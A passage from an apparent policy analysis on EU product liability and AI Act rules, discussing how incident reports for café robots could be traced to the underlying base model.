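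Court cases could later reveal the connection. Article 19 of the product liability directive requires member states to publish final judgments by appeal courts and supreme courts. But such cases can take years, and if the companies settle with all three families, there will be no judgment to publish.

The Commission could close part of this gap when it writes the new machinery requirements for 2028, which have to reflect the AI Act's rules on technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The documentation rules already ask makers to describe how they used other companies' pre-trained systems. If the Commission also required each incident report to include the base model's name and version, authorities could sort accidents by model as well as by brand. However, these requirements will cover only high-risk AI, so the three café robots might still not be covered.
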